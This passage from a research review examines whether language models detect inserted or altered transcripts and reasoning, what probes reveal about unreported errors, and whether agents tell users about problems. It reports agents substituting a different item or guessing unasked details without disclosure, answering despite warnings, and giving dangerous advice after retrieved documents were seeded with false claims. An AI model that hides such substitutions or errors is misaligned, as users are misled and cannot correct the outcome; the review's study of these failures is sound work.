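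These cues help explain why the results vary so much between settings. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate model on coding transcripts and close to chance on chat logs, while GPT-5.2 showed the reverse. The cues also show why a high detection rate means little without a clean control. Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing 88% of inserted transcripts in which the assistant behaved badly. But the researchers had no examples of the model behaving that badly on its own, so they couldn't tell whether it recognised that the transcripts were inserted or denied writing them because of the bad behaviour.

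In *Prefill awareness*, a March 2026 forum post that preceded the study, Africa, Souly and colleagues described the ability as inconsistent and shallow. "Inconsistent" is fair, but "shallow" needs the same caution as Wu's claim about text matching, because a model can judge who wrote a passage only from the evidence it has. An unfamiliar style is evidence that someone else wrote a reply. Whether the task succeeded is poor evidence, because both models and other authors can succeed or fail.

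Irrelevant cues can mislead people too. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found in *The right face at the wrong place* that people confidently rejected an outcome they wanted if they had reached it through an incorrect action. This was a kind of false alarm, because the outcome itself was right.

### Going back to the usual answer

A model can also ignore an insertion without identifying it. If the inserted text argues for blockbuster games, the model may continue that argument for a sentence or two and then choose indie games after all. Wang and colleagues call this resistance and measure it separately from detection. Across the eight models in their main test, the correlation between resistance and detection was only 0.08.

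The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.5 did one without the other.

| Inserted text | Detected the insertion but followed it | Returned to its usual answer without detecting the insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier reply | 4% | 28% |

When the inserted text was the start of an answer that the model had to complete, the model often followed it and only later identified it as text it hadn't written. The model went back to its usual answer much more often when the inserted text was a complete earlier reply, while accepting that reply as its own.

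A model's return to its usual answer is weak evidence that it noticed the insertion, because it would have given that answer anyway. Wang and colleagues checked this by also inserting text that argued for the model's usual answer. Whether the text agreed with the model's preference had a large effect on resistance in all eight models, and a smaller and less consistent effect on detection. Rephrasing the text had a large effect on detection in Anthropic's models but little effect on resistance. Models seem to return to their usual answer because the inserted answer conflicts with their preference, regardless of who wrote it.

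A model can reject an answer that was substituted for its own when the substitute is plainly wrong. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked a model which of two numbers was even, a question it could always answer correctly. In some trials they replaced its answer in the transcript with the wrong one. When asked for a final answer, the model switched from the displayed answer in 74.5% of these trials, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was left in place. These averages include trials in which the model also received advice from a supposed second model.

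The model must have looked at the question again, since copying the displayed answer would have produced the same rate in both cases. But it could have taken the wrong answer for its own mistake. The question was also very easy to check. In the main experiment, where the questions were about the latitudes of cities, the model changed its mind in 32.5% of trials when its earlier answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. Seeing the answer thus made the model more likely to keep it, which probably makes an inserted error harder to correct when the model isn't sure of the truth.

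An edited order falls between these cases. The model has no habitual preference for vegetarian lasagne and can't work out the right dish by calculation, so it can find the error only by comparing its supposed order with the user's request. If it then orders the right dish, the user gets what they asked for, even if the model believes the original mistake was its own. That false belief matters if the user later asks why the wrong dish was ordered or whether the transcript can be trusted.

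### Altered reasoning

Software can also edit a model's written reasoning. In an early informal experiment, *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering* (2025), Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues edited the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B as the models solved mathematics problems. According to a later summary in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the models rarely flagged the edits but were more likely to notice those that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision.

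Napa and colleagues extended this work to four open models (GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B). They altered half of the reasoning traces, left the other half alone, and told the models that someone might have changed the text. A model that guessed would be right half the time. The four models did only modestly better, and often the difference was not statistically significant. Even with the entire second half of the reasoning deleted, most results on two of the three question sets did not differ significantly from guessing.

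Without the warning, the models did not comment on missing halves or on reasoning from another model, so the researchers dropped the unprompted version of the test.

The easiest change to detect was a sentence about the Amazon rainforest added to an unrelated problem. In a version of the test where the models had to continue the altered reasoning, the researchers replaced this sentence with one that was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the previous step. Accuracy then fell below chance for all four models. Similarly, a garden rake in a shop's confirmation stands out without a comparison to the order, but a beef lasagne doesn't.

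Napa and colleagues also changed a single step, told the models what kind of change it was, and asked them to find it. On general-knowledge questions, the models found an added irrelevant sentence in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases. They found a deleted or reworded step in less than 10% of cases. The low score for rewording is not worrying in itself, since a paraphrase with the same meaning is not an error. A deleted step can matter more, but only if the rest of the reasoning depended on it.

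In some successful detections, the model made a real comparison. Kimi K2.5 noticed that a trace going through the answer options in order skipped from G to I. Qwen3 found that a trace had assigned the wrong letters to several answer options, which it could discover only by checking the question. An agent would have to make the same kind of comparison to catch an edited order.

The models were about as good at spotting changes in another model's reasoning as in their own, and no model showed a significant difference on the general-knowledge questions. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models recognise odd reasoning in general and have no special familiarity with their own. Wang and colleagues found otherwise for style in Anthropic's models, but they tested different models, and they tested whether a model could tell who wrote a text rather than whether someone had changed it.

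As with inserted answers, a model may recover from altered reasoning without reporting it. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) interrupts the reasoning of nine open models on 600 problems that all of them could solve. The interruptions include wrong steps, made-up facts and the start of an unrelated train of thought. The models usually recovered and solved the problem, and larger models did so more reliably. Early interruptions did more damage than late ones.

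Changes near the end can still do harm. *Process or Result?* (2025) found that a manipulated ending could lead reasoning models to ignore the correct steps before it. A model given a wrong step in the middle can still work through the rest of the problem, but a wrong result at the end may look like a finished answer. Similarly, an agent that reads in its transcript that an order was completed may see no reason to do more work.

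Napa and colleagues expect the leading commercial models to be best at detecting changes to their reasoning, but they couldn't test them because the companies' services don't let outsiders insert reasoning. Wang and colleagues' study doesn't cover this autumn's flagship models either, since its newest commercial models are Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Outside researchers could still test some of the flagship models, because developers can write complete earlier replies into a transcript even where they can't edit the reasoning. That would also be the most relevant test for agents, because Claude Opus 4.5 detected this form of insertion least often.

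## When internal states register an error that the answer omits

An error can change how an agent processes text even when the agent doesn't mention it. In Cetoli's experiment, for example, models became less certain of the next word after a swap, even when they rarely mentioned the swap. Other researchers have looked for traces of an error inside models and asked why the answer omits it.

### What a probe can show

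A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, its activations, and recalculates them layer by layer before it produces the next word. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

*p* = *σ*(*w*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*a*<sub>n</sub> + *b*), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>)

Here the *a*'s are activations, and the researchers fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* to labelled examples, such as contexts with and without a planted error. The model doesn't change. Real probes use thousands of activations, but in a simplified example with two activations of 2 and −1, weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and *b* = −1, the total is 1.5, so the probe's estimated probability of an error is 0.82.

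A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still distinguished past from present tense almost as well as in models trained on mixed tenses (82.2% against 82.4% for the simplest model). Much of this information came from the models' pretrained word embeddings.

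One way to test whether a model uses the information that probes find in its internal states is to remove that information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of models that solve puzzles such as mazes, doing this had weak effects, or effects similar to those of removing something random.

### A wrong step in the arithmetic

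Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted errors in arithmetic problems with two to four steps. Suppose someone earns $12 an hour for 8 hours and then spends half. The transcript presents an answer to the first step as the model's own earlier reply, and the model has to continue from there. The correct answer is $96, but a corrupted one might be $97 (off by one), $960 (ten times too large) or $20 (added instead of multiplied). The other two kinds of error were a wrong unit and a percentage taken the wrong way round, such as 70% for 30%.

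The dataset contains 500 problems and 1,400 versions of them. For the main test, the researchers compared contexts that differed only in the first answer. They trained probes on every layer of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and ran one model both with and without its thinking mode. The figures in the table are AUROCs, so 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Probe detects the planted error | Best output measure detects it | Same probe predicts that the error spoils the final answer |
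|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.574 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.997 | 0.622 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.587 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.993 | 0.637 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 0.989 | 0.694 | 0.50 |

The output measures, which track how uncertain the model is about the words it produces, showed little sign of the error, and the replies showed even less. Without thinking mode, no model hedged in any of its 258 replies. With thinking mode, only 1% to 2% of replies hedged. When the researchers asked for a confidence score, the models gave one of two extremes, and their error rate was about the same at both.

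Goel and colleagues call this "knowing but not saying". The silence is less surprising given that nobody asked the models about the earlier step and their replies were very short. Qwen3-4B's replies averaged 18 tokens, which leaves little room for a comment. In thinking mode they averaged about 90 tokens, and accuracy on the corrupted problems fell from 27.9% to 1.2%. A length limit may have cut the reasoning off, so the drop is poor evidence that reasoning doesn't help.

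The last column covers only contexts that contain an error, so a probe that responds strongly to all of them can't distinguish which ones will end badly. As Goel and colleagues acknowledge, a signal can detect errors perfectly and still be uninformative about their consequences. A near-chance result in this column therefore doesn't show that the model ignored the error.

The sample was also small, since at most 25 right answers could have turned into wrong ones. The 258 replies cover three conditions, which implies 86 problems, and Qwen3-4B solved only 25 of them (29.1%) when the conversation contained no error. With so few cases, an AUROC can easily be off by 0.1. Still, five results close to 0.5 make it unlikely that these probes predict failure well.

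Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, had Gemma 2 2B add three-digit numbers and trained probes on its activations to predict, just before it answered, whether it would get the first digit of the sum right. The best probe was over 90% accurate. The mistakes were the model's own rather than planted in the conversation, but the result shows that a small model's activations can contain information about whether its answer will be wrong.

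### The visible digits

A probe that distinguishes a transcript saying $960 from one saying $96 might be responding to the extra digit in the text rather than to the model noticing an error. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that digits, units and length correlate with the label in their data.

As their main control, they trained the probe on four kinds of error and tested it on the fifth. Its AUROC was between 0.916 and 1.00 in every case, and between 0.916 and 0.992 on off-by-one errors, the least conspicuous kind. The probe had therefore not just learned the surface features of one kind of error. But different kinds can share surface features. If correct answers in the dataset tend to be round numbers, for example, then off-by-one errors and wrong-operation errors would both tend to produce less round numbers.

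Another of their results makes this worry more serious. A probe on activations averaged over the whole prompt reached an AUROC of about 0.91 at layer 0, where the model has looked up a list of numbers for each token but has not yet related the tokens to one another, so most of the detection was possible from the tokens alone. Goel and colleagues conclude that the signal comes from computation, because a layer-0 probe on the last token is at chance. But the last token is the same in every prompt, so that probe would be at chance either way. The signal appears there after a single layer, which could mean that the layer has copied information about the digits forward.

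*Excess Separability* (2026), a paper about detecting test questions in training data, recommends comparing such a probe with the strongest classifier built only from surface differences. The layer-0 probe is the closest thing here to such a classifier. The gap between 0.91 and 0.99 may reflect a real check of the arithmetic, but it is much smaller than the gap between 0.5 and 0.99.

### Acting on the probe's warning

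If a probe detects errors this well, a developer could use it as an alarm, whatever it responds to. Goel and colleagues tried three responses to the alarm. One added an instruction to recheck. Another had the model write the previous step again. The last generated four versions of the next step and kept the one that looked least like an error to the probe. On 65 corrupted problems with Qwen2.5-3B, the results were:

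| Response to the alarm | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to recheck | 0 | 0 |
| Rewrite the previous step | 21 | 16 |
| Choose among four next steps | 4 | 1 |

The instruction changed nothing, much like Kraishan's reminder to check tool results. Rewriting the step gave the largest net gain, five answers, but it broke almost as many correct answers as it fixed. Choosing among versions was safer. On Llama-3.1-8B it fixed four answers and broke none, but each run took about ten times as much compute.

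Rewriting lowered the share of cases the probe flagged from nearly all to 32–39%, without a matching gain in accuracy. The researchers take this as evidence that the signal the probe detects is not the immediate cause of the wrong answers. A simpler possible explanation is that removing the planted error could correct only a minority of the answers, because these models failed about 70% of the problems even when every earlier step was right.

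Sun, Stolfo and Sachan also had the model redo the word-problem steps that their probe flagged as wrong. The probe flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 right ones. The best prompts left all 22 right steps intact and corrected 11.8% of the wrong ones, about 21, so accurate detection helps only as far as the model can do better on a second attempt.

### A threshold in the wrong place

Sometimes the missing information is already in the model's output probabilities. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave models premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked for a YES or NO answer on whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others had one detail changed, such as an added "not" or two things swapped.

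Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, answered YES to all 1,200, so it was right exactly half the time. But a model chooses its answer by giving every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the researchers compared two of these scores:

*m* = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

The model answers YES whenever this margin *m* is above zero. The margin was above zero for every conclusion, by 4.6 standard deviations on average, so the model answered YES even to the altered ones. But margins were usually higher for valid conclusions than for altered ones (AUROC 0.887), so a higher threshold would have separated the two reasonably well.

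Moving the threshold largely fixed this. The researchers set it at about 2.9, so that any lower margin counted as a NO, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. They chose the threshold on 29 logical structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for all 30. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect. Accuracy rose to 81.4%, and the average margin fell to almost zero, while the ranking of the conclusions stayed broadly similar.

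The threshold also explained much of the effect of wording. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing and answer labels, accuracy fell steadily as the margins moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The 0.6B model already leaned towards YES before it was trained to please users, which suggests that this training did not create the lean in that model.

Only part of the ranking came from checking the premises. A probe on the same model reached 0.962 with the premises in the prompt and still reached 0.817 without them, because many altered conclusions were implausible in themselves. When the alteration swapped two things, the figures were 0.915 and 0.592. The swaps are the better comparison for an agent's work, since a beef lasagne looks wrong only when checked against the order.

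### Three cases

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers might be no better than chance. Suppose a model is asked whether each of four confirmations matches its order. Two do and two don't, and the model answers YES every time. The invented margins below produce these same four answers for each of the three reasons.

| Case | Margins for the matching orders | Margins for the mismatched orders | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of a probe |
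|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | 5 and 4 | 3 and 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Unread information | 5 and 3 | 5 and 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| No information | 5 and 3 | 5 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the model's threshold is wrong, answering YES only when the margin is above 3.5 gets all four answers right. If the activations contain information that the answer doesn't use, no threshold gets more than two of the four right, because the margins are the same for matching and mismatched orders. A probe could still flag the mismatches, since the activations differ between the two kinds of order. If the activations don't contain the information, neither a new threshold nor a probe helps.

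In the 0.6B model, the problem was mostly a wrong threshold. Its best probe had an AUROC of 0.964, only 0.076 above the margin, and the difference was only 0.008 at 8 billion parameters. The results were close to the no-information case when the model had to check an ant's final position after four to six moves on a grid, with the margin scoring 0.538 and the probe 0.581. With two or three moves, the probe rose to 0.704 and the margin only to 0.587, so the model's answer did not use some of the available information. A linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form, so "no information" is the hardest of the three cases to establish.

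Goel and colleagues don't show which case applies to their models. They compared the probe with general measures of uncertainty, but not with the margin between YES and NO on a question such as "Is the previous answer wrong?" That margin might also have revealed the planted error.

The same problem affects a medical study that seems to find much information in a model's internal states that its replies omit. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient messages, of which 144 described a hazard. The model's replies flagged 45% of the hazards, while a probe of its internal states had an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers report the difference as a gap of 53 percentage points. But the two measures aren't directly comparable, because only the hit rate depends on a particular threshold for flagging a hazard. Part of the gap could therefore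 come from where that threshold lies.

The probe may also have relied on whether a doctor or a patient wrote each message. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages for the study but only 68 of the 256 harmless ones, and the rest came from real patients. A probe that detected only this difference would have an AUROC of about 0.83. Even with good detection, the model's misses were hard to correct. The most successful method pushed the model's activations towards those of hazards it had caught, which corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had previously flagged.

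### A result that comes too late

A model can also fail to use information because it computes it too late. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) asked four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters whether short solutions were valid. The models often caught the error when a solution gave 5 + 8 as 16 and then said that Jane had 13 apples, but they usually missed it when the solution gave 16 both times. Qwen2.5-1.5B got only 12% of these cases right, although all four models could work out every sum.

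Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the check to parts of the model that compare the digits of the two numbers. Replacing the activations of just six of these parts substantially changed the verdicts. This shows that the models use these parts, which a probe alone could not show. The comparison happens in the lower and middle layers, but the correct sum becomes readable only in the higher ones. When the researchers copied activations from layer 22 back to layer 1, the sum was available for the comparison. They report that this improved Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by around 81%.

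Such a check would miss an edited order, because the agent's record and the shop's confirmation would agree. Writing out the steps may help, because every layer can then use the written results when the model produces the next word. This could be why extended reasoning brought Villuri's 0.6B model to 90.2%, well above what moving the threshold achieved.

### Contradictory documents

A model can also mention a problem and then disregard it. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing et al., 2026) tested this in conversations where retrieved documents accumulate. In one of six scenarios, a user asks about the benefits of vitamin D and then about high doses. In the third message, the user says that the sources "seem contradictory" and asks which are correct, and in the fourth asks what dose to take. At each turn, software adds as many as five documents, some of which contain planted claims that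 high doses carry no risk.

The researchers recorded whether the third reply acknowledged the contradiction and whether the fourth gave dangerous advice. According to their automated measures, Qwen2.5-7B acknowledged the contradiction in 51% of conversations and gave dangerous advice in 67%, while Mistral-7B acknowledged it in 12% and gave dangerous advice in 18%. Within each of the four main models, acknowledging the contradiction made little difference to the advice.

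This is weaker evidence about noticing than the title suggests, because the user has just pointed out the contradiction. The measure of acknowledgement was also crude because it relied on matching certain words, and "however" alone accounted for 41% to 68% of the matches.

The danger rates are even less reliable. The judge used for most of the experiments agreed with human raters barely more often than chance (kappa 0.12), and people rated only 15% of Qwen2.5-7B's final replies as dangerous. Yu and colleagues therefore present the work as a qualitative diagnosis. They still conclude that the problem grows with model size, but the figures from their human check are inconsistent. For the 32B model, they count ten dangerous recommendations among the conversations that acknowledged the contradiction, but a danger rate of 24% in the stated sample of 25 is only six in total.

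To find out why acknowledgement had so little effect, the researchers trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B's activations at the third message to predict whether the fourth reply would be dangerous. The best probe, at layer 0, was right 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes on deeper layers did worse, which the researchers interpret as information about danger never reaching the part of the model that chooses an action. But with only six scenarios, a probe could reach this accuracy by recognising the topic, if some topics attract dangerous advice more often. The probes' labels also came from the unreliable judge.

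Yu and colleagues also measured the model's attention to earlier text in 50 dangerous and 50 safe replies. If the model had lost track of the contradiction among the documents, it should have attended less to words such as "conflicting" and "inconsistent" in the dangerous replies. It attended to them two to four times as much as in the safe replies, which counts against that explanation. This doesn't show that the model weighed the conflict and overrode it, since a reply that repeats "the evidence is conflicting" before recommending a high dose would also involve more attention to those words. They describe all this evidence as correlational.

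### How much of the silence each account explains

Only the threshold account comes with a measurement of how much of the gap it explains. Villuri's 0.6B model scored 50.0%, moving the threshold raised that to 81.0%, and a probe reached 89.8%. The threshold therefore explains 31 of the 39.8 points between the model's score and the probe's, or nearly four-fifths. The other fifth is information that the output didn't use. At 4 billion parameters the gap was only 1.8 points, with the model at 93.2% and its probe at 95.0%.

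These figures apply to a model that must answer YES or NO to a direct question. An agent that writes "Your lasagne will arrive at seven" hasn't been asked one, and no single margin separates speaking up from saying nothing. It may have something like a threshold for raising a problem unasked, but these experiments didn't measure one. The 81% also comes from a test in which half the conclusions were wrong, and the best threshold would be different for a shop that rarely makes mistakes.

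In Goel and colleagues' study, the models didn't mention errors that nobody had asked about, which is closer to an agent's situation. Probes found that the models' internal states differed when the context contained the error, but the digits themselves could explain much of that difference. The probes don't show that the model had identified the earlier answer as wrong, so it is unclear how much it had to report. Yu and colleagues studied a later step, in which a model has mentioned a conflict but acts as though it hadn't.

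All these models are far smaller than the leading deployed assistants. Most have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest has 32 billion. Villuri's results suggest that a badly placed threshold on simple questions is a weakness of very small models. The 8B model in that study had a different weakness, as 113 of its 1,200 replies included neither YES nor NO, which cut its accuracy to 84.8%.

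Research on Claude suggests that the distinction between used and unused information still matters in a large model. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude can describe some of its internal representations when asked and uses them in multi-step reasoning, while others are harder for it to report. If a mismatched order leaves a trace only in the representations that are harder to report, asking the model afterwards whether anything was wrong may not reveal the error.

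## Telling the user

In a test published in October 2026, a user asks an agent to reorder an insulated tumbler. The agent works out from past purchases that the old one was cream. On the shop's page, it notes that cream "might be a different variant or out of stock" and that a pink one is currently selected. It taps "Buy Now" to see what happens, and the order goes through. In its final message, the agent tells the user that it has reordered the tumbler and gives the model and size, but doesn't mention the colour.

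The case comes from *iPrefBench*, in which agents run errands on a simulated iPhone. A language model plays the user, and the agent can send it a question at any time. This user would have accepted black, so one question could have led to a black tumbler instead of a pink one.

The benchmark does not give a rate for undisclosed substitutions. Only 13 of its 130 tasks involve an unavailable item, and the researchers describe three ways agents mishandled these tasks but do not report how often each occurred. Sometimes agents substituted another item without telling the user. Sometimes they dropped the item, as when one left the usual orange chicken out of a weekly grocery order. Others kept searching, including one that ran ten different searches for a ribeye steak and used up its steps with an empty cart, although the user would have accepted a New York strip from another shop. The agents'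 instructions may have contributed to the repeated searching, because they said not to stop early and to keep trying other approaches.

### Grades of reporting

An agent can report a problem clearly, vaguely, or not at all. In the lasagne example, an agent that has noticed the beef could send any of these replies.

| Grade | Reply to the user | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Silent acceptance | "Your lasagne will arrive at seven." The beef order stands. | Nothing until dinner |
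| Silent repair | "Your lasagne will arrive at seven." The agent has replaced the beef order with a vegetarian one. | Nothing, but the right dish arrives |
| Unmarked oddity | "Your beef lasagne will arrive at seven." | The fact, but not that it is a mistake |
| Vague warning | "There may be a problem with your order." | That something is wrong, but not what |
| Clear report | "The shop confirmed beef instead of vegetarian. I can still cancel it. Should I?" | What is wrong, and what the options are |

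The tumbler message is a case of silent acceptance. If the agent had mentioned the colour, the user might have spotted the problem and cancelled, but would have had to repeat a check the agent had already made. A reply that mentions the beef without objecting to it also leaves the user to repeat the agent's check.

Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, had three small open models repeat a simple tool call that failed at rates from one in five to one in 10,000. Mao distinguishes recognising a failure as abnormal from explaining it at length. The models differed in whether they recognised an identical failure as abnormal, mainly when they weren't asked to explain it. When Mao required an explanation after every failure, its length peaked at 28.4 words at a failure rate of 5% and settled at 17 to 19 words at the rarest rates. Because these explanations were required,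 they are a poor guide to what a model would report to a user unasked.

*From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-point scale to score replies to questions that contain false claims. A reply scores 1 if it accepts the falsehood, 2 if it ignores it and gives a wrong answer, and 3 if it contradicts itself. It scores 4 if it identifies most of the errors but doesn't properly answer the question, and 5 if it identifies the error, refutes it and answers correctly. The scale has no grade for silent repair, in which the model answers the question that the user should have asked. Such a reply could be useful, but it wouldn't correct the user's false belief.

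### Deciding not to ask

Most tasks in *iPrefBench* involve missing details rather than errors. For example, a request to book the usual restaurant for tomorrow leaves out the name, which the agent can find in a log of the user's 3,051 past activities. It also leaves out the time and the number of guests, which only the user knows. Asking for the number of guests takes a similar judgement to reporting an error, because the agent has to recognise that something is unsettled and decide that the user should hear about it.

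The table shows how often seven agents asked for details that only the user knew, and how many of their requests were necessary.

| Agent | Details asked for | Requests that were necessary | Tasks completed fully correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.2% | 65.8% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.7% | 60.4% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.9% | 77.1% | 36.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 15.9% | 75.0% | 36.2% |
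| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 25.7% | 60.4% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 10.6% | 70.6% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 21.2% | 70.6% | 26.2% |

Even the best agent asked for fewer than half of these details. Agents' questions were nearly always clear and answerable, so the difficulty lay in deciding to ask. They asked 2.3 times as many questions when the user's preferred option was unavailable, an obstacle they could see on the screen.

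Agents sometimes considered asking the user about a detail but didn't. Qwen3.8-27B often did this, using its reasoning to justify a guess instead. In other cases, an agent didn't recognize that there was a choice to make. One booked a round trip on the dates that the app had filled in by default, without telling the user.

The agents' instructions told them to ask or confirm, instead of guessing, when a detail mattered and they couldn't settle it confidently. This left each agent to judge its own confidence, and an agent that has reasoned its way to a guess may well treat the guess as settled.

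### Warned, but still giving a number

Permission made a much larger difference when agents also had outside evidence of a problem. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (November 2026) presents SilentGuard, software that checks tool results and can withhold the bad ones. In the main test, seven open models had to find out how many of 400 catalogue records matched two or three conditions. In some runs, the catalogue returned a normal-looking count after ignoring a condition or making a similar mistake.

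SilentGuard detects this with simple arithmetic. Suppose a catalogue holds 120 pasta dishes, of which 45 are vegetarian. The two parts should add up to the whole:

45 (vegetarian) + 75 (not vegetarian) = 120

If the catalogue ignores the word "vegetarian", the first count is 120, which is the whole catalogue. The two counts then add up to 195, or to 240 if it also ignores "not vegetarian". Both sums are larger than the catalogue, so something must be wrong. The check takes two extra queries, and an agent that saw only the first count could not have found the fault.

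| What the agents received | Wrong counts when there was a fault | Right counts when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 73.3% | 86.1% |
| A warning that the count had failed the check | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| The warning and the permission | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| No count, because SilentGuard withheld it | 1.7% | 84.9% |

Together, the warning and the permission cut wrong answers by about three-quarters, but neither did much alone. Permission to admit ignorance helps only an agent that has a reason to doubt its answer. This may be why Kaynar and colleagues' instruction to report unavailable data didn't help agents that had received only half of a sales table.

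An agent can give a number after a warning and still mention the problem. Of the wrong answers after a warning, 40% mentioned it, and the agents' stated confidence fell from 1.00 on sound runs to 0.43. The grading ignored such caveats. If the 40% holds for the runs in the table, about 28% of faulty runs ended with a wrong count that mentioned the warning, and 42% with a wrong count that didn't. The task also asked for a single number, so an agent could reasonably think that a number with a caveat was the expected answer.

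The benefit varied widely between models. With both the warning and the permission, one open model gave no wrong counts and another gave them in 59% of faulty runs. Among three commercial models, GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong in 89.4% of faulty runs with neither, 11.3% with the warning alone and 2.3% with both. With both, GPT-5.6 Terra was still wrong in 35.9% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 45.1%. Sol was the worst of the three without help, so a model that misses silent faults may still respond well to evidence of them.

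Withholding the count works for every model because it takes the decision away from the agent. It also leaves users with very few answers. In faulty runs, the open models' share of correct counts fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, and nearly all the other replies stated the count couldn't be determined.

A more specific intervention helped agents recover. The researchers gave agents documentation for nine public research databases with one filter misnamed, and the agents reported a wrong count in 89.8% of runs. When software rejected any request that contained an unknown filter, wrong counts fell to 21.0% and correct ones rose from 3.5% to 70.8%. An agent can see something to change in a rejected request, whereas a failed count only gives it a reason for doubt. The same is true of reports to people. A warning that half the rows are missing is more useful than one that a sales total may be unreliable,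 because the user knows what to look for.

### Mistakes in the user's own message

Sometimes the error is the user's. *Mis-prompt* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on flawed questions without telling them to look for flaws. One question states that Ortegal, a district in Spain, has three municipalities, names one and asks for the other two. Ortegal has four, but GPT-4o accepted the number three and completed the list with a place that isn't one of the district's municipalities.

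The table gives GPT-4o's F1 score, as a percentage, for each kind of flaw. A model scores high only if it catches most flawed questions and rarely objects to sound ones.

| Kind of flaw | Pointed out a flaw | Tried to correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling, grammar or punctuation | 6.5 | 18.0 |
| Missing information | 40.6 | 14.8 |
| False fact | 73.0 | 48.2 |
| Faulty logic | 41.5 | 44.3 |

GPT-4o almost never pointed out language errors but corrected them somewhat more often, which suggests that it fixed some without telling the user. This counts as a failure on the benchmark, but few users want a comment on a missing comma when the question is still clear. Missing information is more serious, because a model that answers anyway has to guess.

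All 13 models are now old, and they seem to have been able to report more flaws than they did. Three worked examples in the prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's score for pointing out flaws from 42 to 82, and extra training raised Qwen-2.5-32B's from 51 to 98. The questions without flaws came from a different dataset, so a model could have learned to recognise them by their style, which may explain part of the gain.

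Wang and colleagues (2026) found similar results, though their models are also well behind the frontier. DeepSeek-V3 correctly answered 69.9% of questions with false claims by default, 70.2% when asked to reason step by step, and 83.8% after it had seen examples. The examples, like the instruction to look for errors that helped o4-mini so much, show the model that an objection is welcome.

The kind of error also mattered. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered about 75% of questions without errors, 45% of questions that contradicted themselves and 15% of questions that rested on a false claim. Spotting a false claim may take outside knowledge, while a contradiction is visible in the text. The higher score on contradictions is mildly encouraging for agents, since many of the errors they meet are contradictions within the transcript. However, these figures measure correct answers, and a model can answer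 correctly without telling the user about the mistake.

### Findings that get lost between agents

When several agents share a task, the one that notices a problem may not be the one that writes to the user. Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, planted 16 contradictions in four long documents. For example, one contract sends all disputes to arbitration in Singapore, but a later section sends disputes over termination to a court in Tokyo. Ten model configurations reviewed each document alone and as a team of five. In the team, each worker read only some sections, and the team then produced a single report.

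Nine of the ten models missed 21% to 38% of the contradictions when working alone and 74% to 100% when working as a team. The tenth missed nearly all of them either way. The workers' assigned sections didn't match the documents' real structure, so Fukui corrected the assignments and repeated part of the test with Claude Opus 4.7. It found 70 of 80 contradictions when working alone and 12 when working as a team.

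Most of this loss occurs because workers never see the contradiction, not because they see it and fail to report it. A worker who reads only the arbitration clause has no contradiction to notice. This is a problem for the user because the team's report looks as though someone had read the whole document. The figures may overstate the loss somewhat, because Fukui's software cut reports to 8,000 characters before scoring, so any contradiction mentioned later counted as missed.

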